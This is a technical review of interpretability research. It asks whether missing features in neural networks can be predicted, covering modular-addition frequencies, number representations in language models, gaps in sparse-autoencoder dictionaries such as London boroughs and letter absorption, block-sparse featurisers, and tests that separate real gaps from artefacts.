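Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the features a network will learn might be predictable from its initial weights. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how this could happen. They trained a plain network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, which has 11 frequencies, and each neuron ended up with a single frequency.

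A neuron's random initial weights contain some of every frequency. For each one, let $\phi$ be the phase (the horizontal shift) of the wave in the neuron's input weights and $\psi$ the phase in its output weights. The important quantity is the mismatch

$$D = 2\phi-\psi$$

The wave's strength grows at a rate that depends on $\cos D$, while $D$ moves towards zero at a rate that depends on $\sin D$. A frequency that starts strong and with little mismatch therefore grows faster and faster until it dominates the neuron. He and colleagues proved this for small initial weights and for neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU.

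In principle, a researcher could use this result to predict each neuron's frequency before training. He et al. show the competition in detail for one neuron, where the winning frequency started with an advantage, but they don't report how often such predictions would be right across a network. These predictions would also have been unnecessary for working out which slots fill, because the 512 neurons together filled all 11.

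This competition also doesn't explain the gaps that Nanda and colleagues found. Their transformer had 433 neurons that each closely followed a single frequency. If each neuron's frequency had been drawn independently and at random from the 56 available, the chance of even one frequency having no neuron would have been about 2%, but 51 had none. The neurons' frequencies were probably not independent, since all the neurons relied on the same stored vectors for the input numbers. The training method also penalised large weights, which may have favoured using a few frequencies well.

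Other recent work predicts some aspects of the result but not which frequencies a network will learn. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, for any finite group, every neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the learning rule affected the number of frequencies. On addition modulo 31, which has 15 possible frequencies, networks needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to keep 95% of their accuracy after standard training and 9.3 after training with an alternative rule called DFC. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier studies have not fully explained why training produces these waves.

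The order in which a network learns the members of the family becomes predictable when the inputs favour some of them. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes networks that learn representations one at a time, starting with those most prominent in the inputs' encoding of the group. For addition modulo a prime, an encoding that treats all numbers alike gives no such order. Ordinary text favours some numbers over others, so the frequencies that language models learn should be easier to predict.

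### The number helix in language models

Language models represent numbers using waves of particular frequencies. Researchers usually describe each wave by its period, the number of steps after which it repeats. A wave of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one of period 10 tracks the last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the activation for a number *a* as a combination of a straight line and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

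$$h(a)=C\,\Big[a,\;\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\;\dots,\;\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}$$

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes each number with nine values, which are the number itself and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C* turns these values into an activation. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the paper calls the whole shape a generalised helix. The periods 2, 5 and 10 appear as peaks in a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations. The paper adds 100 because it was also strong and was expected in a base-ten system.

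"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix by giving GPT-J an addition problem and replacing the activation for one number with the helix's version of a different number. This raised the model's score for the new answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for a fit using the nine directions of greatest variance. The helix still beat that fit on the 20% of numbers left out of the fitting. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Similar fits worked for the number being added in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

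These tests show that the chosen periods matter for addition, but they don't rule out other periods. The directions of greatest variance worked better than the helix for integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the model may represent something about numbers that the helix lacks.

The search method can also create a false gap. When Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed 360 consecutive integers, a feature with period 2 showed up clearly, but with 361 it did not. A Fourier transform of 361 numbers has no component with a period of exactly 2, because 361 is odd. The feature was present in GPT-J in both cases, and later tests showed that the model uses it.

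### Frequencies that come from pretraining

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had earlier found strong Fourier components with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition. They tested these by filtering out whole ranges of frequencies. Removing the high-frequency components, which include all four periods, reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 27.1%, and removing the low-frequency ones reduced it to 5.9%. The model used the low-frequency components to approximate the size of the answer and the high-frequency ones to get its exact last digit.

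Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues name all of these periods except 3⅓. The 3⅓ wave could be too weak to stand out, or it could be absent because the other waves are enough to produce the pattern.

When the researchers trained the same architecture on addition from scratch, none of the four components appeared. The model still reached 94.4% accuracy, but its answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2 small reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when they gave it number vectors from a model trained on text. So the same architecture, trained on the same task, can have these features or lack them, depending on what it learned before.

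### Does the number base decide?

The periods 2, 5 and 10 suggest that a language model should have the periods that divide a power of ten. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of this in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained a 300-million-parameter language model on ordinary web text, then used linear probes to read a number's remainder from its vector. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

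| Remainder after dividing by | Probe score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 96.1 |
| 10 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 34.9 |
| 3, 7 or 9 | near 0 |

The principle correctly predicts that 3, 7 and 9 are missing, but it fails for 4, which divides 100 but has a low score. The neurons that add numbers and months in Llama 3.1 8B fit the principle about equally well. Their cycles include six of the eight divisors of 100 greater than 1, but not 4 or 25.

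Fu and colleagues also found that a peak in a Fourier transform is not enough to show that a slot is filled. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger signal at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe scores were near chance because other differences between the numbers hid the wave. When the researchers replaced each number in the training text with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probe scores fell to chance. Models need to learn which words and other numbers each number occurs with before the waves become usable features.

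To test the effect of the base directly, they trained networks from scratch on six-digit addition in three number systems. In base 10, probes could read remainders for 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. In base 15, they could perfectly read those for 3, 5 and 15, which filled the previously empty slot at 3, as the principle predicts. For base 16, the principle predicts readable remainders for 2, 4, 8 and 16, but the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance.

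The researchers' explanation is that 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor greater than 1. A network can find the last digit of a sum in base 10 by solving two smaller problems, one modulo 2 and one modulo 5. It can't split the problem this way in base 16, because 16 is a power of 2. This is a better principle than the base alone, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, so a base such as 12 or 9 would be a fairer test.

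How numbers are split into tokens also affects which periods a model learns. When nine-digit numbers were split into three-digit tokens, each part of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, and networks trained with either of two optimisation methods learned the expected periods. When every number fitted into a single token, no sum wrapped around, and the frequencies again varied with the optimisation method and the random seed.

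## Members of known categories that are absent from feature dictionaries

Nanda and colleagues could check their small network for every possible frequency. A large language model has too many features of too many kinds to check exhaustively, so researchers mostly study them through an SAE's dictionary. When the dictionary has no latent for a member of a familiar category, the model can often still answer questions about that member correctly.

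Familiar categories, such as the boroughs of London or the letters of the alphabet, have a known set of members, so a researcher knows in advance how many latents to look for, but not which directions they should point in.

### London boroughs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from early 2024. When asked, the model could list all of London's boroughs, and it could name tens of individual streets in many areas. But even in the largest SAE, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

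They searched for each concept by giving the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then described what activates each latent, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. A description of mid-twentieth-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but one with "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass. The search could miss a latent that was only the sixth most active, or one that Claude described too broadly, so the true share may be somewhat higher than 60%.

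A borough without its own latent may still be present in the SAE's output. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The model itself might represent some boroughs this way, as combinations of more general features. In that case there would be no separate feature for a larger dictionary to find.

### How common a concept has to be

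Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts get a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. They also counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that people mention often almost always had a latent, and those that people rarely mention did not. The gaps among the elements therefore depend on how often people write about an element, not on its chemistry.

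Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts, and the threshold was similar in all four categories. Let $f_{50}$ be the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of having a latent. In all three SAEs it was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

where $N_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of latents that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Many latents in the larger dictionaries never fired:

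| Latents | Share that never fired | Alive latents | $f_{50}$ is slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

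Michaud and colleagues explain why frequency should matter so much with a simple model in which every feature is either on or off. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the SAE's loss if it has no latent, but only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. If feature $i$ occurs in a share $p_i$ of inputs, giving it a latent lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary with $N$ latents contains the $N$ most common features. By Zipf's law, a rough regularity in language, the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as common as the first. The rarest feature to get a latent should then have a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues also suggest a link with Zipf's law, but only as speculation.

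The threshold is only approximate. The name count included some false matches, such as the verb "lead" counted as the metal. The threshold also depends partly on the sample size, because a latent that fires about once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million, in which case it would count as dead. Because the SAEs' training text was so similar to the model's own, the researchers couldn't tell which of the two the threshold applies to.

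Even so, this result matters to anyone who predicts a missing feature, because a feature that nobody has noticed is probably rare, and most dictionaries would lack a latent for it whether or not the network has the feature.

### First letters and their exceptions

Rarity can't explain every missing latent. Words that start with S are common, and language models can usually identify a word's first letter. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the 26 first-letter features to test SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and found the latent whose encoder vector was closest in direction to the probe.

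Every letter had one or a few latents that stood out, so a researcher who only compared directions would conclude that all 26 letters had a latent. But no SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the latent is right when it is active) with recall (how many of the true cases it is active for). The latent for S in one SAE had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though both the probe and the model handled that word correctly.

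Another latent, which represents the word "short", had taken over the main latent's role. Its vector had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine with the "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly on this word as the main latent normally does, so it contributed about the same amount of that direction. Switching it off affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its vector, switching it off had no significant effect. They call this takeover *absorption*.

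Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and both of length 1. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with these encoder vectors $w$ and dictionary vectors $d$, where $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

$$w_1 = u-\delta v,\quad d_1 = u, \qquad w_2 = v,\quad d_2 = v+\delta u$$

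On most words that start with S, the activation is $u$ and only the first latent is active. On "short" the activation is $u+v$, so the first latent has strength $1-\delta$ and the second has strength 1. The SAE then rebuilds

$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v+\delta u) = u+v$$

which is exactly right for any $\delta$. But the total strength is $2-\delta$, so training pushes $\delta$ towards 1, where the first latent is silent on "short". (In this version $d_2$ grows longer than 1. If it had to keep length 1, the total would still fall from 2 to 1.41, as in the example of the blue square.)

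In a simulation with four artificial features, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the latent for the general feature activated only when that feature occurred without the specific one. The effect was weaker but still present when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

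The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other people had trained. They counted a case only if the letter's own latents did not activate at all and a single other latent clearly had the largest effect, so they probably underestimated how common absorption is. It was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. A larger dictionary therefore has latents for rarer concepts, but its latents for common concepts have more exceptions. In principle, if a dictionary had a latent for every common word that starts with a given letter, a general latent for that letter might almost never activate and would appear to be missing.

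### Pieces on a chessboard

Board games provide larger families with a known number of members. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from chess games and one from Othello games. The lists didn't include the positions of the pieces, but earlier studies had used linear probes to read those positions from the models' activations.

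In chess, each of 12 kinds of piece could be on any of 64 squares, which gives 768 possible features, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has two colours of disc, which gives 128 possible features. In chess, 32 of the 768 will be missing from any network because pawns can never be on the first or last rank.

To measure how many of these features a dictionary contains, the researchers defined its *coverage*. For each property $g$ in the list $G$, they found the latent that best detects it and averaged the F1 scores:

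$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\;\max_{i,\,t}\;F_1\big(f_i > t\,f_i^{\max};\; g\big)$$

Here $f_i^{\max}$ is the maximum strength of latent $i$, and the latent counts as active when its strength exceeds a fraction $t$ of that maximum. A dictionary with a perfect detector for every property would have a coverage of 1.

Coverage averages F1 scores over all slots, so it can differ from the share of slots that are filled. Suppose a latent for a knight on f3 is active only when a knight is there, but misses half of those positions. Its F1 is 0.67. A dictionary in which every latent is like this has the same coverage as one with perfect latents for two thirds of the slots and nothing for the rest, even though the first dictionary has no missing features.

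Karvonen and colleagues also measured how much of the board they could reconstruct from all the latents together. They selected latents that were at least 95% precise for a particular piece on a particular square, and predicted that the piece was there whenever any of these latents was active. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces can help locate each of them, even though it isn't a general detector for any one of them. A dictionary could therefore be enough to reconstruct most of the board even if many combinations of piece and square had no latent of their own.

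The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. They also introduced a training method that gradually changes the sparsity penalty from $\sum_i f_i$ to $\sum_i f_i^{\,0.2}$, which is closer to counting the active latents. This method improved both scores over standard training. The chess and Othello models were the same throughout, so they must have contained at least some of what the standard dictionaries lacked.

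### Changing the size or the seed

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which shows that its dictionary was missing information. Others behaved like latents the smaller SAE already had and could replace them, so they are not evidence that its dictionary was incomplete.

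The larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet appear to contain both latents that split a feature from a smaller dictionary and latents for something new. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the next has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones. This splitting uses up latents without adding a new place. Templeton and colleagues also found a group of latents about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries, with nothing similar nearby in the smallest.

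Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In EleutherAI's comparison, only about half of the latents matched. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* suggests that this happens partly because many different sets of latents can cover the same curve or surface equally well. The random starting weights then determine which set the SAE learns.

In real networks, it is hard to tell whether a latent found in only one of two dictionaries corresponds to a real feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, avoided this problem by using artificial data made from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. They trained ten block-sparse featurisers, the SAE relatives that Fel and colleagues used to hold all the curve orientations in one block, and varied only the random seed. Some features, including the straight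 lines and spheres, had their own block in almost every run. Others had one in only some runs, but every feature had one in at least one.

This is a good argument for retraining before concluding that a feature is missing, but the setup suited the method unusually well. The featurisers had twice as many blocks as there were features, and every feature was equally common. In a real network, a feature far below the frequency threshold might be absent from all ten dictionaries.

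### Many latents on one manifold

A dictionary can also run out of latents because it uses too many of them on a few common manifolds. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among the features. If feature $i$ gets $n_i$ latents and then has a remaining loss of $L_i(n_i)$ each time it occurs, the best division minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with } \sum_i n_i = N$$

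For a feature that is simply on or off, one latent is enough and a second is useless. But on a manifold, each additional latent may lower the loss a little more. Michaud and colleagues let this loss fall as $n^{-\beta}$ and the frequency of the $i$th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, that number is

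$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

so a larger and larger share of the latents goes to manifolds that the SAE has already found.

A single manifold is enough to cause this. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, only the most common feature was a manifold, and all the others were on or off. When $\beta$ was small, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

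Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. They consider the strongest evidence against it to be their experiment on circles whose points varied in distance from the centre, in which extra latents soon stopped helping. They also found that few latents in SAEs for Gemma-2-2b pointed in nearly the same direction as another latent. In one of these SAEs, they examined the latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, and none of those neighbours ever fired.

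Their estimate of $\alpha$ suggests the opposite, but it may contain a mistake. The estimate is about 0.5 to 0.7, well above the $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 that they measured on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. They based it on how quickly latents become rarer down the list, with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. Under their own formula, the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and remove the conflict. The frequency threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't show which exponent is smaller, because their model gives a threshold close to $1/N$ whenever either one is the smaller and is close to zero.

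There is better evidence that real SAEs spread a manifold over more latents than they need, even if the number is not in the millions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. It rebuilt each manifold from a few latents, adding the most useful ones first, and measured how much of the manifold's variance they recovered. A manifold that occupies three dimensions would ideally need only about three latents, but the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions.

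The researchers call this pattern *dilution*. On the temperature manifold, for example, Goodfire describes one latent for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other. On the manifold of years, some latents respond to the last digit, so they are active every ten years, and others respond to the decade. Someone looking for a latent for 1987 might find none, because a latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s together identify it.

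It is possible to regroup the latents afterwards. The study records whether each latent is active ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = -1$) and fits a model from physics, the Ising model:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. $J_{ij}$ is large and positive when two latents tend to fire together, and large and negative when they rarely do, as with latents for different parts of the same curve. In a small test on days, colours and temperature, grouping latents by $J_{ij}$ worked much better than grouping them by the angles between their vectors. It also revealed a manifold the researchers had not been looking for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

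### Blocks that hold a whole manifold

Regrouping would be unnecessary if the dictionary kept each manifold in one piece, as a *block-sparse featuriser* (BSF) is designed to do. It rebuilds an activation as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ holds the $b$ vectors of block $g$, $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates and $S$ contains the $k$ blocks for which $\lVert z_g\rVert$ is largest. Only the length of $z_g$ decides whether a block is active, so the coordinates can take any direction.

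In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel and colleagues first tested block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) on artificial data made by adding points from several known shapes. They matched each shape to the block that best predicted when it was present, then measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The three BSF versions had an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the best possible 0.99, while an ordinary SAE had 0.53. The SAE did worse even when they compared its best few latents with a single block.

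Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so for the image model DINOv3 the researchers compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation with the same accuracy. A large share of those bits records which entries are active. For example, choosing 64 active latents from 32,768 takes about 664 bits. If the same vectors form 8,192 blocks of four, choosing 16 active blocks takes only about 164. BSFs are less flexible, since the vectors in a block have to be active together, but they still needed fewer bits than SAEs at every dictionary size and level of sparsity tested. Blocks of two to four vectors were the most efficient, and blocks with 16 available dimensions typically used only about three.

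Jerpelea and Ananthram found a smaller but still large advantage in their independent test on artificial data. The next table shows the average $R^2$ when the features occurred independently and when some tended to occur together. Two rows are for an SAE whose latents they regrouped afterwards.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, first regrouping method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
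| SAE, second regrouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping became less accurate when features were correlated, because it relies on which latents fire together, and unrelated features can also fire together. The correlations did not affect the BSF.

But BSFs still divided some manifolds between two blocks, usually with each block holding a different set of the manifold's dimensions. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, and allowing more active blocks made the problem worse. A modified selection rule, in which blocks with overlapping directions compete to be active, raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features in DINOv3 and CLIP were spread over several blocks.

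For a continuous concept, a BSF could make gaps easier to interpret. In a block that held every year, 1987 would be a position instead of a latent, so it couldn't be missing just because the dictionary had no entry for it. If activations never reached part of the manifold, the cause would more likely be the network or the text the researchers used. BSFs seem less likely to help with boroughs, which are separate items. Fel and colleagues also suspect that current blocks are a poor match for language.

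### How to tell the two kinds of gap apart

A researcher could begin to explain a gap by testing whether the model can use the missing concept, as Templeton and colleagues did with the boroughs. If it can, it must represent the necessary information somewhere. If it fails, the result is less clear, because the prompt may not bring out what the model can do. GPT-J, for example, named more capitals with a predicted function vector than with ten examples.

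The next step is to train a linear probe for the concept in the layer that the SAE was trained on. For a borough, the examples should describe the place without naming it, since otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising the name. Kutluozen and Internò showed that even a random representation can allow accurate probes, so the probe should do better on new examples than both a probe trained on shuffled labels and one trained on an untrained copy of the network.

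If the probe works, the researcher can also run it on the SAE's reconstructions. If it still works, the dictionary contains the information, probably spread over several latents. If it fails, the information is in the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. Inputs that the probe classifies correctly but that don't activate the closest latent are worth checking for absorption.

The researcher can then train more SAEs with different seeds, sizes and sparsity penalties. The frequency threshold gives a rough target for size. If a borough's name appears once in 50 million tokens, a dictionary needs about 50 million alive latents for an even chance of including it. Training a small SAE on text about London, where the name is more common, may take much less compute. It would also help answer the question Templeton and colleagues left open, because a latent that appeared only in the specialised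 SAE would suggest that the original SAE missed it because of its training text. Such a latent, like the curve latents that filled empty orientations, is most convincing if the SAE was trained without using the prediction.

Steering can test whether the model uses the feature. The effect of adding the vector to an activation is weak evidence, as it was for function vectors. A better test is to remove the probe's direction from activations on ordinary text and check that the model gets worse at questions about the concept but not at similar questions about other things. Removing a random direction of the same size should have much less effect.

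Together, the tests suggest these explanations:

| Model's behaviour | Probe | SAEs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the concept | Works | At least one has a matching latent | Gap in the catalogue |
| Uses the concept | Works | None has a matching latent | Gap in the catalogue, or a combination of more general features |
| Uses the concept | Fails | None has a matching latent | A feature in another layer, or one that a linear probe can't read |
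| Fails even with good prompts | No better than the controls | None has a matching latent | Gap in the model, or a wrong rule |

Every borough on the list is a real place, so for the boroughs the last row would mean a gap in the model. When only a geometric rule predicts the slot, the last row could also mean that the rule is wrong.

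## How often predicted features turned up

So far, researchers have not completed all four steps of a gap prediction and found the predicted feature in any network case, though most cases include some of the steps. In the table, "Predicted first" means that someone said what the slot should contain before the search began, and "Independent" means that the search did not use the rule. An empty cell means that no figure or baseline exists.

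| Case | Rule | Slots | Filled | Predicted first | Independent | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendeleev's elements (Scerri's count) | Columns of similar elements | 18 | 9 | Yes | Yes for gallium | |
| Curve detectors | Same detector at every orientation | | Several | Gaps noted only | Mostly | |
| First letters, Gemma-2-2b | Alphabet | 26 | 26 | Yes | Yes | Linear probe |
| London boroughs, largest dictionary | Official list | 32 | About 60% | Yes | Yes | |
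| Frequencies modulo 113, five networks | List from mathematics | 280 | 20 | No, all checked | Yes | |
| Shuffles of five cards, eight networks | List from mathematics | 48 | 19 | No, all checked | Yes | |
| Doubled frequencies, plain networks | Each frequency brings its double | 49 | 27 | No | No | About 10 by chance |
| Remainders in bases 10, 15 and 16 | Divisors of the base | 10 | 6 | Partly | No | Chance score of 0 |
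| Arcs between weekdays | Arcs represent time of day | 7 | 0 | Yes | No | Unrelated phrases, random directions |
| Cycles of 7 and 12 in Llama's addition | Addition by rotation | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes | |
| SAE crystals | Parallelogram or trapezoid | | | No | No | |
| Word analogies | Parallelogram | 19,544 | All known; 65.6% recovered | Answer hidden | No | Nearest neighbour of *c* |
| Function vectors, GPT-J | Parallelogram | 8 | All known; 7 beat the extracted vector | Answer hidden | No | Extracted vector |
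| Words and roles | Grid | 14 | All known; $R^2$ of 0.951 | Answer hidden | No | 0.973 for familiar combinations |

An average of the "Filled" column would be meaningless because the figures measure different things. Mendeleev's 9 out of 18 is a success rate for predictions, the 20 out of 280 is the share of a complete list that some small networks used, and the 65.6% is how often a search picked the right word from a vocabulary that already contained it.

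### Why some slots fill

Even for a closed set, such as the alphabet, the number of members doesn't show how many will turn up as features. The share that turned up ranges from 7% for the frequencies to 100% for the letters. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether one member can substitute for another. A language model that could not represent Thursday would make mistakes on text about Thursdays, and its feature for Friday would not help. But almost any handful of frequencies gives correct sums modulo 113, so a network with five of them gains little from a sixth. The boroughs can't substitute for each other either, but people rarely write about some of them, and rare features tend to be missing from dictionaries.

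Nobody can calculate how often predicted features turn up in an open set, where there is no list of the features that should exist. Any three SAE latents define the fourth corner of a parallelogram, so an empty corner may not correspond to a missing feature.

For continuous properties, whether a predicted feature turns up depends mainly on whether the inputs take the values in between. Photographs contain curves at every angle, so it would have been surprising if InceptionV1 had lacked features for some of them. Text, however, doesn't refer to any day between Tuesday and Wednesday. Time of day could have filled the arc between those two days, but Gupta and colleagues found that the model represents it elsewhere.

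The source of the rule also matters. For the small networks, the exact slots could be calculated mathematically, but not which ones a network would fill. Rules that take the training data into account, such as the one based on the number base, are better at predicting which slots are filled. From plots of known features, researchers correctly predicted the missing curve detectors, but wrongly predicted that the arcs between weekdays represent time of day and that models add days by rotating around the circle. A plot can therefore be a reasonable source of ideas, though three predictions are too few to estimate a success rate.

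### How a wrong rule can seem to succeed

Even a large dictionary doesn't contain a latent close to every possible vector, because activation space is too big. A vector predicted from a wrong rule may therefore have no close match. Among 16,384 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, the one nearest to an arbitrary vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with it. With 34 million directions, the figure would still be only about 0.11.

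A predicted vector is not arbitrary, however, because the researcher builds it from known latents. If *a*, *b* and *c* are unrelated and have length 1, the point $b-a+c$ has length $\sqrt3$, and its cosine with *c* is

$$\frac{(b-a+c)\cdot c}{\sqrt3}=\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\approx 0.58$$

A latent that has a cosine of 0.7 with *c* and is orthogonal to *a* and *b* has a cosine of 0.40 with the predicted point. That is about five times the cosine expected by chance, but it comes entirely from the latent's similarity to *c*, not from the rule.

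Matches are even easier to find in a two-dimensional plot. If a circle of weekdays lacks Thursday, the missing day's share of the plane is one seventh. If the directions of 16,384 latents were spread evenly around the plane, about 2,300 would fall in that share, and some of those would probably be active on text about dates. A match in two dimensions means little unless the latent also matches in the other 2,302 dimensions.

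One real feature can also count as several finds, because of the partly redundant latents that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes.

Next, someone has to decide what the latent represents, and a wrong description can still score well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows a latent that is active on the letters "Sant" in all five of its example texts, in words such as "Santorini". A language model described it as responding to past-tense verbs. This description scored 0.92 in an automatic test where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, perhaps because the scoring model noticed the same letters marked in every example. A person who hopes to find a particular feature could also accept a wrong description.

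Failed searches are also less likely to be published. The size of this bias is unknown because nobody knows how many people have tried a gap prediction and dropped it. Li and colleagues did report that their first search for crystals found mostly noise, and Engels and colleagues reported finding few circles. The failed predictions about weekdays were worth publishing because they tested a well-known idea. There is less reason to write up a failed search for an obscure latent, since it doesn't contradict anyone's view.

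Other sciences have faced the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper warns that false discoveries become more likely as the set of possible explanations grows. It also describes how psychologists responded to false positives in their own field, partly through *pre-registration*, in which researchers file their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data. Researchers who predict features from gaps could easily do the same by publishing the predicted vectors, with a description of each feature, before training the SAE that will test them.

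### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

Testing an interpretability method on a network with random weights can show whether it finds features that the network never learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the models' weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a control, they also gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, so that there was nothing consistent to find.

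For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on example texts. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in further examples were the ones that activated the latent. Trained and random networks scored similarly across model sizes, and both scored far above the control.

Heap and colleagues print two randomly chosen latents for each of eight layers of the largest model. Averaging their figures gives:

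| | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Score, all 16 latents | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Score, the 8 latents from layers 16 to 28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Entropy, the same 8 latents | 0.52 | 0.09 |

Entropy here measures how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. In the later layers, the untrained network's latents were mostly active on a single token, such as "apply", which makes them easy to describe. The trained network's latents were more varied and scored lower, although eight latents are a very small sample. The score seems to depend more on how simple a latent is than on what the network has learned.

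Other researchers disputed what this implies. In the online thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one reply accepts the results but attributes them partly to the scoring method. Another quotes a bet that good SAE features from random networks would be much worse than those from real language models. A third points out that Anthropic had made the same comparison in 2023. Its researchers found many single-token latents in a small random network but could not make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have learned something from trained networks, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

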